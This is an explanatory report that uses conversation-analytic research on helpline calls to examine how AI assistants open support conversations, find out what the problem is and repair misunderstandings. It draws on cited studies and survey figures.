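# What conversation analysis of helpline calls reveals about failures in AI support dialogue

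## How conversation analysis studies support calls

Conversation analysis is the study of recorded, naturally occurring interaction, turn by turn, to find how people get things done in talk. Harvey Sacks developed it in California in the 1960s and 1970s with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, and some of his first recordings were calls to a suicide prevention line. Analysts have continued to study helplines since then. Many people now bring the same sorts of trouble to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI support dialogue is any such conversation, whether the trouble is personal, medical or practical. Analysts can examine the written record it leaves with many of the tools they built for phone calls.

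### Helplines and their remits

A helpline is a service that people phone, or sometimes message, to get help from someone they usually do not know. The call-taker may be a volunteer, a counsellor, a nurse or an officer. *Calling for Help* (Baker, Emmison and Firth, 2005) collects studies of computer help desks, a peer support line, a children's line, Swedish primary care, a poison information centre and consumer services, which have little in common except that people phone them.

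A helpline's remit shapes what its call-takers say. On some lines they mainly listen, while on emergency lines they send help. *Delivering healthcare at a distance*, a study of 196 calls to Healthdirect Australia, points out that health lines often work much like a visit to the doctor. Hepburn, Wilkinson and Butler describe several more arrangements in *Intervening with Conversation Analysis in Telephone Helpline Services*. Kids Helpline in Australia has a policy of helping young callers find their own solutions, so its counsellors mostly avoid telling them what to do. At the NSPCC, the British child protection charity, officers judge whether to refer a case to social services. When researchers recorded the calls, officers were referring fewer than 20% of them. In the rest they generally gave advice, often to callers who wanted someone to step in.

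A helpline's remit also limits what call-takers may do. Parents call Australia's Child Health Line about sick babies, but the nurses there may not give medical advice. Hepburn and colleagues report that one way nurses get around this is to recast the problem as one of parenting or child development, on which they may advise and do so with obvious authority. Someone who read the transcript without knowing the rule might think the nurse had missed the point of the question. Anyone who compares an AI assistant with "what call-takers do" therefore has to specify which call-takers they mean and what rules those call-takers work under.

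### From a recording to a claim

Conversation analysts study recordings of calls that would have taken place anyway. According to AQR (2009), an introduction by analysts at the University of York, they use recordings because people who describe a past conversation remember only part of it and slant their account, and no one can recall it down to the silences and overlaps.

The analyst then transcribes the recording in a notation that Jefferson invented. Numbers in round brackets give the length of a silence to the tenth of a second, square brackets mark where two people talk at once, colons show a stretched sound, and degree signs enclose quiet speech. For example, a caller might answer a piece of advice with "°Yeah° (0.8) I s'po::se." An ordinary transcript would show "Yeah, I suppose", which a reader might count as agreement. The quiet start, the silence and the drawn-out last word suggest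 that the caller is about to object. Hoey and Kendrick (2018), in *Conversation Analysis*, advise against leaving out any such detail, because the analyst cannot know beforehand which details the speakers are using.

Most studies start with something an analyst notices rather than with a hypothesis, as Clift and Mandelbaum explain in *Discovering a Candidate Phenomenon*. The analyst then searches other recordings for more cases of the same practice, along with near misses, and revises the description until it fits. This is slow work. Hoey and Kendrick mention doctoral theses based on 10 to 50 hours of recordings, whereas a company can now sort hundreds of thousands of AI conversations by machine.

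Conversation analysts pay special attention to exceptions, because they can show that a rule exists. Hoey and Kendrick give the example of the rule that one person speaks at a time. If someone whispers to a neighbour while a third person is talking, two people are speaking at once. This apparent breach supports the rule, because the whisper shows that the whisperer knows whose turn it is.

Claims rest on next-turn evidence, meaning what a person's next turn shows about how they understood the turn before it. AQR gives a neat case. Someone says "why don't you come and see me sometime". If the other person says yes, they heard an invitation. If they apologise and explain how busy they have been, they heard a complaint. The analyst does not have to guess which it was, because the second speaker has already treated it as one or the other. (The second speaker may have got it wrong, of course.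 Then the first speaker has a turn in which to put it right, and analysts look at that turn as well.)

The restriction is deliberate. *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk*, a study of silence in psychotherapy, states that "only what the participants make observable to each other is observable to the researcher". The York analysts admit that the method therefore suits questions about how people behave, not what they think or feel. A collection of cases also can't show by itself that one way of talking works better than another, so researchers need further evidence. For example, conversation analysts noticed that patients seemed more likely to raise a further concern when a GP asked whether there was "something else" than when the GP asked about "anything else". A randomised trial then confirmed that the two wordings differed in the concerns they drew out, but few findings about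 helplines have that kind of backing.

### The basic concepts

Seven terms do most of the work in studies of support calls.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | A run of turns in which each makes a certain kind of next turn expected | A call-taker asks "Are you at home?", hears nothing, and asks again, because an answer was due. |
| Pre-sequence | Turns that prepare the way for an action such as a request, and may make it unnecessary | A caller asks "Are you open on Sundays?" and the call-taker offers her a Sunday appointment before she can ask for one. |
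| Preference | The pattern by which some responses, such as acceptance, come quickly and plainly, while others, such as refusal, come late and with reasons | "Love to" accepts an invitation to a support group; "Well, um, it's just that Tuesdays are hard" declines it. |
| Repair | The ways people deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding | A caller says her father rings every night, the call-taker says "Every night?", and she changes it to "most nights". |
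| Troubles-telling | Talk in which someone recounts a difficulty and the listener attends to the teller more than to a solution | A caller says "I was up with him till four again" and the call-taker says "Till four, oh no." |
| Alignment | Going along with the activity under way, for example by letting a story continue | "Mm hm", halfway through the caller's story. |
| Affiliation | Showing support for the other person's feeling or stance | "That was a rotten thing for him to say." |

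In conversation analysis, preference refers to how people usually deliver a response, not to what they want. Even a caller who longs to refuse an invitation will usually delay the refusal and give an excuse.

A response can show alignment without affiliation, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. "Mm hm" lets a story go on without taking the teller's side. "How awful, have you spoken to the school?" takes the teller's side but cuts the story off, because the caller now has a question to answer. An AI reply that opens with a line of sympathy and moves straight to a list of steps may follow this second pattern.

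Hepburn and colleagues describe a real case that illustrates several of these concepts. A health charity had added a question about ethnicity to its monitoring form, and its call-takers were having trouble asking it. In one call, a woman is explaining that, after a long illness, doctors have finally "put a name to it". The call-taker agrees with her and then asks for her ethnicity. The caller responds with a repair, "I beg your pardon", which shows that something has gone wrong. The call-taker treats it as a problem of hearing and repeats the question. Sue Wilkinson, who studied the charity's calls, thought the trouble arose because the question had no pre-sequence and no connection to the talk before it. One call could not show which explanation was right, but callers responded to the abrupt question in this way often enough for Wilkinson to recommend a short lead-in, such as "Just before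 you go, may I ask you one or two questions".

### From Los Angeles to Loughborough

In 1963 Sacks was a fellow at the Center for the Scientific Study of Suicide in Los Angeles, where he had access to recorded calls to the Suicide Prevention Center. According to AQR, some of what he heard was far from ordinary, such as callers describing how others had laughed off their threats of suicide. But callers also complained, made requests, agreed and disagreed, as people do every day. Sacks had not set out to study conversation, but he began working out how they did these everyday things. His 1966 dissertation, "The search for help: No one to turn to", took its title from the calls.

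Histories of conversation analysis often begin with the 1974 paper on turn-taking by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson. Michael Lynch, interviewed in *Podcast episode 37* (2024), prefers to start with the lectures Sacks began giving in 1964, which puts the suicide prevention calls near the beginning of the field.

Other researchers applied the method to emergency calls in the 1980s. In 1992, John Heritage and Sue Sefi published the study of health visitors and new mothers that started conversation-analytic work on advice. According to Alexa Hepburn and colleagues, helpline research became its own field in the 2000s, with symposia in Denmark and Italy, the *Calling for Help* collection and a special issue of a journal. Carly Butler, Hepburn, Jonathan Potter and Sue Wilkinson then founded the Helpline Research Unit at Loughborough University, which has worked with more than a dozen helplines.

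Most earlier research had aimed only to describe, but the Loughborough group also wanted to help the services improve. In their workshops, they play a recorded call, stop it at a point where the call-taker had a choice, and ask the call-takers attending what they would say next and how. The group starts from the premise that call-takers are already highly skilled and cannot easily put into words what they do. This premise is sensible for training, but using call-takers' skill as a benchmark for AI needs more care, because the researchers assumed much of that skill at the outset and had few measures of what happened to callers afterwards.

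### How an AI support dialogue differs

In a text conversation with an AI assistant, the user writes first, at any length, and the assistant replies with one finished turn. A call-taker who begins to advise may hear a sharp breath from the caller after five words and change course mid-sentence, but the assistant gets no reaction from the user until its whole reply has been sent.

An example from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which described an update to the GPT-5 model then behind ChatGPT, shows the difference. A frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. In the reply OpenAI offered as a model of good behaviour, ChatGPT thanks him, tells him that no aircraft can do this, sets out five grounding exercises, explains how stress can produce such feelings, suggests three kinds of people he might talk to, gives a crisis number,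 reassures him, and asks what frightens him most. On the phone, those actions would probably take a dozen turns, and the caller's response to each would affect the next.

Long AI turns also make the user's next turn weaker evidence of how he took them. If he answers only the closing question, it is hard to tell whether he accepted the suggested exercises, ignored them or never read that far. He can also leave without replying, and the transcript won't show whether he was satisfied or in despair. Typed text has no overlapping speech or tone of voice, and a ten-minute gap between messages may mean only that the user was doing something else.

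Spoken systems bring some of this back but also create new problems. *Designing conversations for the digital age*, by Brandt, Hazel and Sideridou, describes their work since 2022 on Dora, an AI system that phones patients of Britain's National Health Service, for instance after cataract surgery. Human designers wrote Dora's early scripts, and the speech software turned their full stops and question marks into pauses. Patients took a pause to mean the question was over and answered, but Dora was already speaking again and did not register the answer, so they had to repeat it. The analysts rewrote the question to remove the misleading pauses. Since the end of 2023, designers of such systems have been replacing fixed scripts with language models, so the analysts are now working out how to turn their findings into instructions for a model.

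Developers first train an assistant on a large amount of text, then adjust it using examples of good replies and ratings of the replies it produces. For the 2025 update, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal responses and some of whom rated the model's. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Models can also do the rating. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training in which the model wrote two responses to an invented scenario and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Both human and model raters judge a finished reply, usually without seeing a caller's next turn. This may well favour replies that look complete on the page, though this is conjecture.

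### How many people use AI for support, and what counts as failure

Survey estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely, largely because the questions and respondents differ. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, or roughly one in five chatbot users, since only about half of the adults used chatbots at all. In the same survey, 20% of adults under 30 reported this use, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

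Reported use is higher when the survey question is broader. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. In YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*, 6% of Americans said they had used AI for therapy and 25% for advice on a personal matter, though many of the therapy and advice conversations may have been similar. The Washington Times (2026) reports a RAND survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought a chatbot's help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

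The companies count conversations and users instead. Anthropic sampled Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% sought personal guidance, most often on health or work. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and warned that the estimate might change substantially as its methods improved. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, when OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, more than 1.3 million people a week would have been having such conversations.

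In this report, a failure is something an assistant does or leaves out that makes a person less likely to get the help they need, as shown by the person's next turns or by harm discovered outside the conversation. A difference from what a call-taker would have done is a reason to look for such evidence, but it is not a failure in itself, particularly because conversation analysts disagree about whether their method can be used to judge talk as good or bad.

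## How a support conversation opens

Friends on the phone may take around ten turns to reach their first topic. Korbut's *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?* lists the steps into which Emanuel Schegloff and later researchers divided those turns: the phone rings and someone answers, the two establish who is speaking, they exchange greetings, they ask how each other is, and they start on the first topic.

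People who phone an institution skip much of the usual opening of a phone call. *‘I’m a bit concerned’* (Potter and Hepburn, 2003) reproduces an emergency call in which the call-taker answers "Mid-City Emergency" and the caller, in the next turn, reports that somebody has just vandalised a car. The call-taker answers and identifies the service with the same words, and neither speaker asks how the other is.

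According to *The telephone nursing dialogue process*, a review of research on nurses' calls, a nurse typically greets the caller, gives their name and title, and soon asks why the person is calling. Some helplines open with an offer of help and others don't, which changes what the caller has to do next.

### What the call-taker's first words ask for

Counsellors at Kids Helpline answer with only the organisation's name. Emmison and Danby (2007), in *Troubles announcements and reasons for calling*, connect this to the line's policy of listening without promising solutions. Because the counsellor hasn't offered anything yet, the caller, who was between 5 and 18 at the time of the study, has to explain why they are calling.

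Callers typically open a call in two steps. First they announce a trouble. For example, a girl might say that her best friend has stopped speaking to her. Then they give a reason for calling, which is often that they don't know what to do. The caller may simply be expressing helplessness, but Emmison and Danby noticed that saying this also shows she has said enough about the trouble and is ready for the counsellor's advice. A counsellor who started advising after the first step would be doing so before the caller had said why she rang.

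Sometimes the counsellor can't tell what a caller's announcement is for. One girl, calling with a friend beside her, reported that the friend had no credit on her mobile phone. Emmison and Danby think the counsellor may have heard this as a hint that the helpline should supply some. Later in the call the counsellor told the caller, "I'm not really sure what we can do for you". The line also gets a lot of prank calls, and counsellors listen for giggles and whispers, so a guarded early response may have little to do with the caller's trouble.

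Other helplines ask straight away. In *How can I help?*, Leydon, Ekberg and Drew (2013) studied 52 calls to specialist nurses on a large British cancer helpline, where callers first speak to a frontline call-taker who transfers them. The handover caused difficulties for both nurses and callers. "How can I help?" is an awkward question for someone who may have just explained this to the call-taker. The researchers identified four elements in the nurses' openings that together eased the transition, and recommended a script for the nurse's first turn.

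Some comparative evidence suggests that the wording of the opening matters. *Emergency or Not?* (Kent and Kevoe-Feldman, 2024) cites work by Cromdal and colleagues on emergency calls, in which some call-takers gave only the name of the service and others also asked what had happened. Callers who were asked this more often described the trouble instead of requesting help, and the call-taker could then move more smoothly into their own questions. The finding does not show whether help reached callers any sooner.

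### How callers lead up to the trouble

Even on police lines, most callers don't open with a plain request. In an earlier analysis of police calls by Alexandra Kent and Charles Antaki, 28% of callers opened with a request and no description, 18% described a situation and also asked for something, and 49% only described a situation. A description leaves the call-taker to judge what the situation requires.

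In calls to the NSPCC, the word "concerned" often leads up to the report of abuse. Potter and Hepburn examined 50 calls, answered by 12 officers, from people reporting the abuse of somebody else. In 30 of them, the caller or the officer began with "concerned", "concerns" or something equivalent. For example, a man says he is concerned about a child who lives next door.

Potter and Hepburn treat this as a kind of pre-sequence, based on what both parties do next. The officer has to interrupt with the consent procedure for the research. He says "before you go on" and afterwards apologises for stopping the caller, so he has evidently heard the start of something rather than a finished report. The caller then says again that he is concerned before describing the shouting he hears through the wall.

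The word "concern" suits a call in which the caller knows what he has heard, but the officer knows what counts as abuse and what the NSPCC can act on. If the caller opened with a flat claim of abuse, the officer would have to ask how he knew, which can sound like disbelief. A concern may be well founded or mistaken, and they can work out which together. People who report their neighbours also risk looking like busybodies, and expressing concern shows their motives in a decent light.

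Calls develop differently from there. The neighbour's call turned to facts about the family, and the officer referred the case to social services. In another call, a grandmother was "a bit concerned" about her granddaughter. Almost thirteen minutes in, the officer told her she had "very little evidence". By then the officer was talking about her assumptions as much as about the child.

Officers supply the word "concerns" or "worries" themselves when a caller gets stuck. One woman mentioned a young child, broke off, and said she had no solid evidence. The officer suggested "a chat about what your concerns are". Officers in these calls always used the noun at this point. Potter and Hepburn argue convincingly that "concerned about" would oblige the officer to say what the concern was before the caller had.

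The exceptions support the argument. A health visitor who phones about "a child on my caseload" goes straight to the facts, because her job explains both how she knows and why she cares. A young caller says outright that her friend has been sexually abused. The officer does ask how she found out, but in words that treat the abuse as fact, to avoid sounding doubtful. Potter and Hepburn left out calls from people reporting their own abuse, and those callers may well begin differently.

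Callers to emergency lines have a higher threshold to meet, and some open by seeming to disqualify themselves. Kent and Kevoe-Feldman searched 470 calls to a British police centre and 1,432 to an American emergency line, and found 32 callers who prefaced their reason for calling with "not an emergency" or a close variant. Nearly all of them then described something that might be an emergency or might soon become one, such as debris in a traffic lane or a bus driver who seemed unwilling to let a passenger off. A caller who opens this way presents the case as borderline and leaves the call-taker to decide, which also protects the caller from blame for ringing. None of the call-takers took the preface literally and ended the call.

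One man, stranded with his family and with the car keys locked in the boot, told the first call-taker that this wasn't a huge emergency. The call-taker transferred him, and when he explained the problem again, he dropped that preface and began by mentioning his seven-year-old. He perhaps felt surer of his claim to help once the first call-taker had put him through.

Call-takers' patience has limits. In one call in the collection, a man said that it was not an emergency yet but could become one, and asked for time to build up to it. He talked at length about a friend's difficulties. The call-taker asked twice where he was, then told him that three other emergency calls were waiting. The man said he was going to kill himself and hung up. Kent and Kevoe-Feldman read this as frustration at losing control of the conversation, though it's unclear from the recording what he had been building up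 to. The call-taker had a reason to hurry, but an AI assistant has no queue, so it could let someone take as long over an opening as they like.

### What people say to a machine that answers

In an AI support dialogue, the user writes first, with at most a standing offer of help above an empty text box. The first message therefore has to include any greeting, announcement or request the user thinks necessary. A general assistant also has no narrow remit. "Concerned" fits a call to a child protection line, and "not an emergency" only makes sense when the service is for emergencies, but someone who brings a trouble to ChatGPT has much less to go on when deciding how to phrase it.

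Korbut's study gives some idea of how people open a call when they know a machine is listening. He examined 100 phone calls that the municipal call centre of a large Russian city received within several minutes on one day in May 2019. The chatbot was simple and matched keywords in what callers said to one of several dozen topics, such as whether an application for documents had gone through. It greeted callers, introduced itself as a virtual operator, named the call centre and asked "What is your question?"

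Callers often ignored the greeting, but callers to human emergency lines do too. Many cut their inquiry down to a single word, as they would for a search engine, which is better evidence that they spoke differently to a machine. Some also adjusted their speed, volume and intonation to make themselves easier for the machine to recognise.

In 26% of the calls, silence followed the chatbot's first turn. After four seconds it told the caller, "Please, don't be silent". Korbut found several things happening in those silences. One caller apparently hadn't realised it was her turn, and said "hello" twice to check whether anyone was there. Another was struggling to word her question. A man was grumbling about the machine to someone else in the room. Another woman asked her question, got no immediate reply, and took the delay to mean she had worded it badly. She reworded it twice before the machine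 spoke over her. It had probably just been waiting to make sure she had finished.

Korbut concludes that callers treated the chatbot as a conversational partner, though a poor one. They also fitted their openings to what they thought it could understand, and users of AI assistants may do the same. Someone used to typing keywords may describe the end of a marriage in six words, so a short first message doesn't necessarily mean that the user has little to say. This extrapolates from a 2019 keyword system, and people used to language models may write to them quite differently.

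### Do assistants treat the first message as a complete request?

The most direct evidence comes from *What is "conversational" about conversational technologies, products, and services?* (Stokoe, Albert and Pearl, 2026), which tried the start of a real phone call on machines. In the original call, a woman rang a holiday company and said she was "a lady of a certain age" to explain why she was phoning instead of using the website. The salesperson laughed along and let her continue. The woman added that she didn't know what she had pressed now, and got another laugh. She then said what she wanted: "I'm trying t'do a booking."

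Stokoe and colleagues gave her lead-in to two versions of a bank's chatbot. The earlier one sent the user to a different chat on the bank's website or to the phone (which such chatbots are partly there to relieve). The 2025 version asked her to type her message again. An OpenAI language model, in 2026, did understand what she was getting at. Its reply contained, in order:

- a greeting, "Good evening!", which came later than a greeting should
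- "Oh", as if at a piece of news
- reassurance that she needn't worry
- sympathy about how frustrating websites can be
- an assurance that she had come to the right place, which she had not questioned
- permission to put the computer away and rest her eyes
- an offer to handle the technical work
- a proposal to do things "the old-fashioned way", by talking
- two questions, about where she wanted to go and on what dates.

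The salesperson's laugh was brief and returned the turn to the caller immediately. It showed affiliation by going along with her joke at her own expense, and alignment by letting her continue. She then said a little more about the muddle she was in and made her request in her own words. Much of the model's reply is kind, and its sympathy is appropriate, but it takes over the job of stating the request. Once it has asked where and when, the obvious thing for her to do is answer. The questions also assume that she wants to book a holiday. She did, but a woman who wanted to cancel one could have started with the same words, and she would have to correct the model before she could make her request.

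Stokoe and colleagues infer that designers build chatbots and language models mainly around the request itself, and that these systems miss much of what people do before making it. They are wary, though, of grading any talk as good or bad conversation. Their comparison for language models is one reply to one line from a sales call. That reply does not quite fit the claim that assistants treat a first message as a complete request, because it plainly prompted for a request still to come and treated only the lead-up as complete.

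OpenAI's example reply to the man frightened of aircraft fits the claim better, since ChatGPT advises him at length before asking him anything. But OpenAI picked that example to make a point, so it can't show how often assistants reply this way.

A long first reply can be defended as more convenient in a text chat, where the user has to wait for an "mm hm", read it and then write again. A caller on the phone can hear it and keep talking. Counsellors who work by text face the same problem. *When 'listeners can't talk'* (Danby, Butler and Emmison, 2009) compares the openings of phone and web counselling sessions at Kids Helpline. It examines small responses such as "Mm hm", with which a counsellor invites the client to continue an unfinished account, and formulations, in which the counsellor puts part of the account into other words. Counsellors used formulations in both media, though either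 medium could make turn-taking harder to manage. A formulation may suit an AI assistant better than "mm hm" because it gives the user something to correct.

Larger datasets offer only indirect evidence. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examines logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Grounding is the work two parties do to make sure they understand each other. A first-turn message had a 12% chance of dealing with a problem of understanding in WildChat and an 8% chance in Bing Chat. When it did, the chance that the next message would too rose to 30% in WildChat and 32% in Bing Chat. Smooth starts also tended to continue. The chance that a message moved the conversation forward rose from 32% to 47% in WildChat, and from 23% to 44% in Bing Chat, when the previous message had done so.

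If early trouble leads to more trouble, a hasty first reply could cause problems later in the conversation. But harder tasks would produce the same pattern whatever the first reply was like, and the figures don't show whether the user had finished explaining before the assistant answered. The logs also cover every sort of use, from coding to homework, and models from before March 2025.

Conversation analysts were slow to study this material, partly because it is so new. In *AI in situated action*, Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 studies of people interacting with robots, voice assistants and other AI systems. Openings and closings were among the three main themes. They first submitted the review in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT came out, too early to cover much work on language models.

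A better test would need first messages from real AI support dialogues, the assistants' replies, and what the users wrote next. The Kids Helpline calls suggest comparing children who write "My dad's moved out and I don't know what to do", who are ready for an answer, with children who write only "My dad's moved out", who may not be. If assistants give both groups the same five suggestions, the children who sent the shorter message should be more likely to reply that the problem is something else.

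## Finding out what the problem is

When a child tells a counsellor that her dad has moved out, the counsellor still doesn't know when he left, whether she is safe or what she wants to happen. Call-takers find out by asking questions, checking their understanding and clearing up misunderstandings as they emerge. This builds what researchers call common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that both parties share.

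### Open, closed and either/or questions

An open question lets callers choose what to tell, while a closed question limits them to a yes, a no or a single fact. British ambulance call-takers use both, in an order set by software. In *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, Booker, Shaw and colleagues (2018) analysed 48 calls to the 999 emergency line from 2016 and 2017. Booker rode with ambulance crews and picked out patients whom a GP or a similar service could probably have treated. The call-takers, who are not clinicians, read out scripted questions that sort callers by urgency, and the ambulance service audits how closely they follow the wording.

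The script begins with an open request, "tell me exactly what's happened". One caller answered that their 88-year-old father had been unwell for a while, that they didn't like the look of him and that he might have pneumonia. This was a reasonable answer, but the call-taker couldn't enter it in the software. The call-taker asked what was happening to him that morning, then immediately changed the question to what symptoms he had. The caller then said he wasn't eating, was incontinent, weak and a bit delirious, and had a cough.

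In 65% of these calls, the caller was phoning about somebody else. Such callers often know what they have seen but not what it means. An open question lets them describe it, but can also produce a long story. One care worker described in order how a woman hadn't answered her door, came down looking "unstable", went up to change and came down again. The call-taker had to ask what "unstable" meant before learning that the woman couldn't stand properly and had a pain in her stomach.

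Closed questions are quicker if the caller knows the answer, but either/or questions gave callers particular trouble. In one call, about a patient having a flare-up of a chronic pain condition, the scripted question was "did she faint or nearly faint?" The relative on the line didn't know and asked the patient, who said she had been feeling weak and dizzy. The call-taker asked again for one of the two answers. The relative said no, and then, after more than two seconds of silence, added that the patient had been close. The call-taker then asked only whether she had nearly fainted. The relative said "Well yes", and the call-taker announced that help was being organised. Booker and colleagues point out that the wording of the final question favoured a yes. The patient may well have nearly fainted, but the relative's answer changed from no to yes without anyone learning anything new about her.

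### Checking and repairing

A call-taker can also say what they have understood and let the caller confirm or correct it. While the care worker was still telling her story, the call-taker asked "didn't answer the door did you say", and the care worker confirmed it. Hepburn and colleagues describe an NSPCC call in which a father reporting an attack on his son was too upset to say much. The officer stated the next detail for him, that the boy's head had hit the wall, so he only had to whisper yes. When Kids Helpline counsellors restate their understanding of what a child has said, the child can correct them too. With any of these checks, a tired or deferential caller may agree to something that isn't quite right.

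People use repair when something has already gone wrong. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) describes the four main types, which differ in who points out the problem and who fixes it.

| Who points it out | Who fixes it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | A caller says "She rang on Monday, sorry, Tuesday." |
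| The listener | The speaker | A caller says "He's gone again", the call-taker asks "Who has?" and the caller says "My son." |
| The speaker | The listener | A caller can't think of the word for the woman who weighs the baby, and the call-taker says "The health visitor?" |
| The listener | The listener | A caller says her appointment is on 31 June, and the call-taker says "The 30th, I think." |

People generally prefer to let speakers fix problems in what they themselves have said. The ambulance call-taker who switched from "what's happening" to "what symptoms" repaired their own question. The call-taker who asked what "unstable" meant pointed out a problem and left the care worker to fix it.

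Sometimes a misunderstanding shows only in the reply. A caller says her daughter won't eat, the call-taker asks about weaning, and the caller explains that her daughter is fifteen. Conversation analysts call this third-position repair because the caller corrects the misunderstanding in the third turn. She can do so only if the reply shows how the call-taker understood her. If the call-taker had said "That sounds hard," which fits a baby or a teenager, the caller would have had no reason to correct anything.

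### Questions that do not fit the call

In one call in Booker's collection, the call-taker asks question after question without finding out what the caller wants. The caller, a professional carer, had found on her morning round that a resident had died in the night. The GP surgery was not yet open. She felt she had to tell someone in authority and wanted help confirming the death, so she rang 999.

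A carer told the call-taker that she thought "the lady's passed away" but wasn't sure, and was just going to check. The call-taker asked whether the woman was awake. The carer said no, and that the woman felt cold. The call-taker asked her to go and confirm whether the woman was awake and breathing. Nearly nineteen seconds later, the carer reported no sign of life.

The call-taker then told her to lay the woman flat on the floor and remove any pillows. The carer said she didn't want to be "pulling her about". The call-taker answered that they had to try their best to help her. The carer took away the pillows but said that she couldn't lift the woman and that the woman was "definitely a hundred percent gone". The call-taker acknowledged this but still pressed her to give the woman the best possible chance. The carer eventually went along with the instructions to resuscitate someone she knew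 to be dead.

The call-taker had reason to be cautious, because the carer had begun by saying she was unsure, and ambulance services design their scripts to risk sending help needlessly rather than miss someone they could save. But as the carer became more certain, the call-taker treated what she said as reluctance to follow instructions and never asked why she was ringing. Asking "You think she died in the night, and you need someone to confirm it?" would have made this clear early, though the script might still have required the call-taker to continue. Booker and colleagues attribute the trouble to the caller and call-taker having different agendas, and note that callers often can't see the institutional reasons for the questions. They selected calls that had led to an ambulance for a problem a GP could probably have dealt with, so their collection can't show how often a script goes wrong.

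In the health charity call described earlier, the caller responded to an abrupt question about ethnicity with "I beg your pardon", and the volunteer repeated the question without explaining why the charity wanted to know. Other volunteers avoided the awkwardness by leaving the question out. Some asked where the caller was born, and some guessed, saying things like "I presume you're White British".

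Besides the short lead-in to the monitoring questions, Sue Wilkinson suggested a second lead-in before the ethnicity question, such as "And one other question, if I may". The "and" marks the question as one of a series. She also recommended a standard wording with a choice of answers, a brief explanation afterwards (for instance, that the charity's funders need the information), and training volunteers to ask about ethnicity rather than presume it. Wilkinson was in effect asking for more of a script, so scripts can't be the whole problem. The charity's callers needed to know why they were being asked about ethnicity, and the carer needed a call-taker who could depart from the questions when her answers no longer fitted them.

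### Language models that do not ask

A language model can fail at this stage by not asking a question, by asking one that doesn't fit what the person said, or by apologising for a misunderstanding without repairing it. These faults are worth distinguishing because a developer who corrects one may make another worse.

The most direct comparison with human supporters is now old. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, online English lessons, and chats in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation, told it to play that role, and compared its message with the human one.

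They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and bare acknowledgements such as "I see". They mention that the two kinds of question can be told apart by putting "OK" in front. This sounds odd with a clarifying question ("OK, do you mean your sister?") but natural with a follow-up ("OK, how long has this been going on?").

The table gives the share of each kind of message in the emotional support chats. The last column gives the shares when the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions and acknowledge more.

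| | Human supporters | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, told to do more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 42.3% |
| Bare acknowledgements | 12.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Across the three collections, GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than human messages to do any of these things. In one lesson, a student said that being leader of the class was like being its president or mayor. The teacher checked by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5's reply was that this was great to hear and that being leader was a big responsibility.

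Part of the gap comes from the way the researchers counted. A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, and a model that writes in paragraphs will hardly ever send one. The human supporters were also crowd workers, not trained counsellors. The difference in follow-up questions is harder to attribute to the study's design, and it matters more for support because follow-up questions get a person to say more.

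Shaikh and colleagues also looked for the cause in training. They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on pairs of replies with one marked as better, and tested it at intervals. The longer they trained it, the less often it asked questions or gave acknowledgements where a human supporter had. In their synthetic training data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Models that other researchers had trained on human preferences showed similar declines. These results give some support to the conjecture that raters who judge a single finished reply favour one that looks complete, since a question leaves the reply unfinished.

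*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* adds evidence from real use, though not specifically from support. In the WildChat and Bing Chat logs, the models clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. The paper's headline finding, that models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, comes from this comparison. But the paper also covers conversations in which a person played the assistant, and that person clarified in only 2% of turns too. On this measure, the models clarified about as often as a human in the same role.

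In the same data, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models and 3% with the human assistants. About one in ten sessions among returning WildChat users began with the user repairing or rewording an instruction from the previous half hour. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed between the collections, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, did the labelling. Still, the models often seem to have handled uncertainty by answering several possible questions at once. A user with a coding problem can skim such a reply for the useful part, but someone in distress may find that harder.

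Lachenmaier and colleagues tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that did not, usually because part of the question was missing or made no sense. When a problem has no answer, a model should point out what is wrong or decline to give a number. GPT-4o did so 41% of the time and Claude 42%. The best of the five models, Microsoft's Phi-4, did so 45% of the time, and a DeepSeek model only 18%. The models often gave a wrong answer but mentioned that something was odd, as Claude did in about 70% of the cases where it answered wrongly. The models were instructed to put their final answer in a box, which may have nudged them towards giving one.

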